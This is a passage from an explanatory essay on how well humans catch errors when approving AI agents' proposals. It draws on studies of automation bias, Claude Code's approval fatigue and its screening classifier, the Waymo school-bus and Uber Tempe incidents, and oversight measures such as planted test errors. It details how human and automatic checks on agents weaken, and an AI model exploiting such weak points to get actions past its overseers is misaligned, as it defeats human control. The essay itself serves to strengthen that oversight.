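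Other experiments give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, and correct advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7 per cent understates how often the experts gave in to wrong advice. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

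People can also be too sceptical. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If a reactor's cooling is failing, rejecting correct advice to cut the feed could be as dangerous as following incorrect advice to increase it.

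Good advice seems to help in control rooms. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that recommended procedures and settings. The system reduced participants' reported workload. A plant would also need to know how often its operators would accept a wrong setting, which workload scores don't measure.

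### Programmers who approve an agent's work

The closest evidence about AI agents comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six small tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

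Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the mistake, they still rated their confidence at least four out of five. The seven advanced programmers caught 57 per cent and the six beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The operators at T2 had about ten minutes in all.

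Companies rarely publish how often people approve an agent's requests, but Anthropic has done so for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

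The testers refused dangerous commands 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a loss of attention that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". An automatic classifier that screens each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a year's work, but low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent.

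How much of this applies to a plant depends largely on how often the agent asks for approval. If operators at Yokkaichi had to approve a valve movement every 15 minutes for years, their job would resemble clicking through Claude Code's requests. A proposal to rescue a failing reactor is more like the plans that Claude Code presents before a large task. Users reject 39 per cent of those plans, so they evidently read them, though many of the rejections may be a matter of taste.

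There is good reason to expect plant operators to catch mistakes better than paid testers, because they know their equipment, can compare a proposal with live instruments, and may be standing near the reactor. But a programmer can often undo a bad command and usually has enough time to check it, while a plant operator may not.

### What automation does to attention and skill

Pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew fully by hand.

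The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided all the errors the researchers recorded. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more of these errors.

The researchers then gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the warning. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An operator could notice an odd temperature reading and still approve the agent's proposal without checking a second thermometer.

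Manual skill may suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice. An operator who only approves setpoints gets little practice at moving the valves or working out what is wrong, and will get even less as the agent improves.

### From one error in 1,000 to one in 2,000

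Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an agent's proposals is wrong and the operator catches half of the wrong ones. The chance that a proposal is wrong and still goes ahead is

0.001 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The operator has halved the number of errors, which is useful but far from the tenfold reduction that HSE's planning figure for alarms allows.

An operator who has to approve more actions will probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes. The table assumes a catch rate of 50 per cent at the lowest volume, and for higher volumes it uses the catch rates of Anthropic's testers early and late in their sessions. No plant has measured this relationship, so the figures are only illustrative.

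| Proposals a year | Wrong proposals | Share the operator catches | Errors that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5% | 95 |

The number of errors that go ahead rises 190-fold when the number of proposals rises 100-fold. The volume in the last row is close to that of Google's cooling controller, which makes about 105,000 decisions a year. The operator would stop five mistakes by reading the 100,000 proposals in that row.

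The fall in the catch rate matters most at a plant where the safety calculation assumes very good operators. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and operators catch 90 per cent of errors, one proposal in 10,000 will be wrong and still go ahead. If they catch only 5 per cent, the figure is about one in 1,050, nearly ten times as high.

However, a better agent can make up for a less attentive operator. If only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong and the operator catches 5 per cent of those, about one proposal in 10,500 is wrong and still goes ahead. That is about a fifth of the original rate of one in 2,000. The reactor would be safer, but the plant would have a weak case for keeping the approval because the operator would contribute almost nothing.

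Needless refusals can also do harm. Suppose the operator in the original example rejects 2 per cent of correct proposals. Over 1,000 proposals, the operator would refuse about 20 good ones and stop half an error on average, which is about 40 good proposals refused for each mistake caught. Those refusals do little harm if the agent is trying to save steam, but they could be dangerous if some of the 40 would have prevented a runaway reaction.

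### The school bus in Austin

A person can also turn a machine's correct action into a wrong one. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic had to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

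An empty Waymo vehicle approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver had passed, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

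These findings are preliminary and do not explain the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised the possibility that the worker saw an outdated picture or did not have a US driving licence. The worker's location rules out Waymo's team in the Philippines. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey's staff also argue that the incident casts doubt on all seven companies' statements that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works only if the vehicle can recognize that the advice is dangerous. A vehicle can reject advice to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall. In this incident, however, the vehicle requested advice because it could not reliably tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it was poorly placed to reject a wrong answer.

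Waiting would have delayed the vehicle by perhaps a minute, while driving on could have killed a child, so Waymo could reasonably require more than one person to answer "No" before a vehicle passes a possible school bus. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March.

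### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test a driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on a public road in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and the car was going 39 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going.

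Uber's driving system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take control during that second, but the system gave no alert when it began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

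Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB found that she had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. Her task was very monotonous, since Uber's test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had a camera facing its operators but did not supervise them properly.

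The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the NTSB's distinction between the cause and the contributing factors inconsistent, given how badly people monitor reliable machines.

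Criminal law distinguished more sharply between Uber and its backup driver, Vasquez. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

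Uber made two changes to its system that did not require a more attentive operator. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it set the Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. It also gradually removed the one-second delay.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases like this as "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

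The Tempe crash fits her argument only in part. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had full control of the brakes and was watching a video. But Uber had decided to delay the braking, disable the Volvo's system and leave one person alone to watch an uneventful road, and only Vasquez was convicted. If the bus in Austin had been letting a child cross, the worker in Michigan could have become the obvious person to blame, despite having less control over the vehicle than Vasquez had.

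An operator who catches half of an agent's errors prevents half of the harm, but nobody is likely to investigate the accidents that did not happen. The operator has approved every error that goes ahead, so final approval can prevent real harm and still give the company someone to blame.

A defender of human approval could argue that naming a responsible person makes that person more careful, and that making decisions maintains their skills. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, which reviews earlier research, provides some evidence for the first claim. It reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or for accurate decisions can reduce automation bias in flight simulators. Operators who can refuse a proposal without getting in trouble with a manager can also alert the plant to its agent's mistakes.

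The claim that liability and final approval keep operators skilled is weaker. The pilots in Casner's study were responsible for their aircraft and could overrule the autopilot, yet many had lost track of tasks that it usually did for them. Operators have to use a skill to keep it, for example by diagnosing a fault themselves before accepting the agent's diagnosis. An engineer's seal requires more of this practice than a confirmation button does, because the engineer has to direct the work.

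Human approval protects against an AI system's mistakes when the approver has time to investigate and real authority to say no. If a plant sends an operator 300 proposals a shift and complains about each refusal, it loses most of that protection but is still liable.

### Measures that help people catch errors

Warning people about automation bias takes little effort and seems to work. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which participants who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were not. The EU AI Act already requires designs that help overseers stay aware of the bias. Adding a colleague was less useful, because crews who decided together were as prone to the bias as individuals. A second reviewer at a plant should therefore probably form an opinion before hearing the first reviewer's.

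People also rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its answer, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The operator of the overheating reactor might choose a feed setting, then see that the agent proposes 60 per cent. A large difference between the two settings would be a reason for the operator and the agent to check again. Deciding first takes time, so a plant might use this procedure for planned changes and keep a simpler one for emergencies.

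Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. This supports ADMITBench's requirement that an agent list the readings behind its proposal.

Better displays may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a new screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. With only 12 people, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

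*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. Showing crews what the automation was doing helped them when it controlled individual components, such as interlocks. The experiments did not show the same benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent would do.

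The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If an operator can accept a setpoint with one click but must type a number and a reason to refuse it, the screen encourages acceptance. This is another reason to have the operator enter the setpoint instead of confirming it.

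Another approach is to reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six of these, about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent overall, so the commands the classifier missed also tended to be harder for people to catch. Plant managers with good automatic checks therefore should not assume that operators will catch their usual share of the dangerous commands those checks miss. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

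*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and that they should take part while it works. At a reactor, the operator could confirm the agent's diagnosis before the agent plans a response. Approving one diagnosis and one plan may also hold an operator's attention better than approving 30 valve movements. Casner and colleagues suggest regular practice as a remedy for lost thinking skills. Plant operators could practice by handling simulated faults without the agent.

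A plant can measure how often its operators catch mistakes by occasionally showing them a wrong proposal that the plant's controllers are set to ignore. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and across all the tasks a previous failure made no difference. If a recent obvious failure does help people catch mistakes, the effect fades quickly, so the tests would have to continue.

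By the 3/r rule, the operators would have to catch about 30 planted errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in ten. At one planted error a week, that would take about seven months. If the operators check every proposal more carefully because it might be a test, that is an added benefit.
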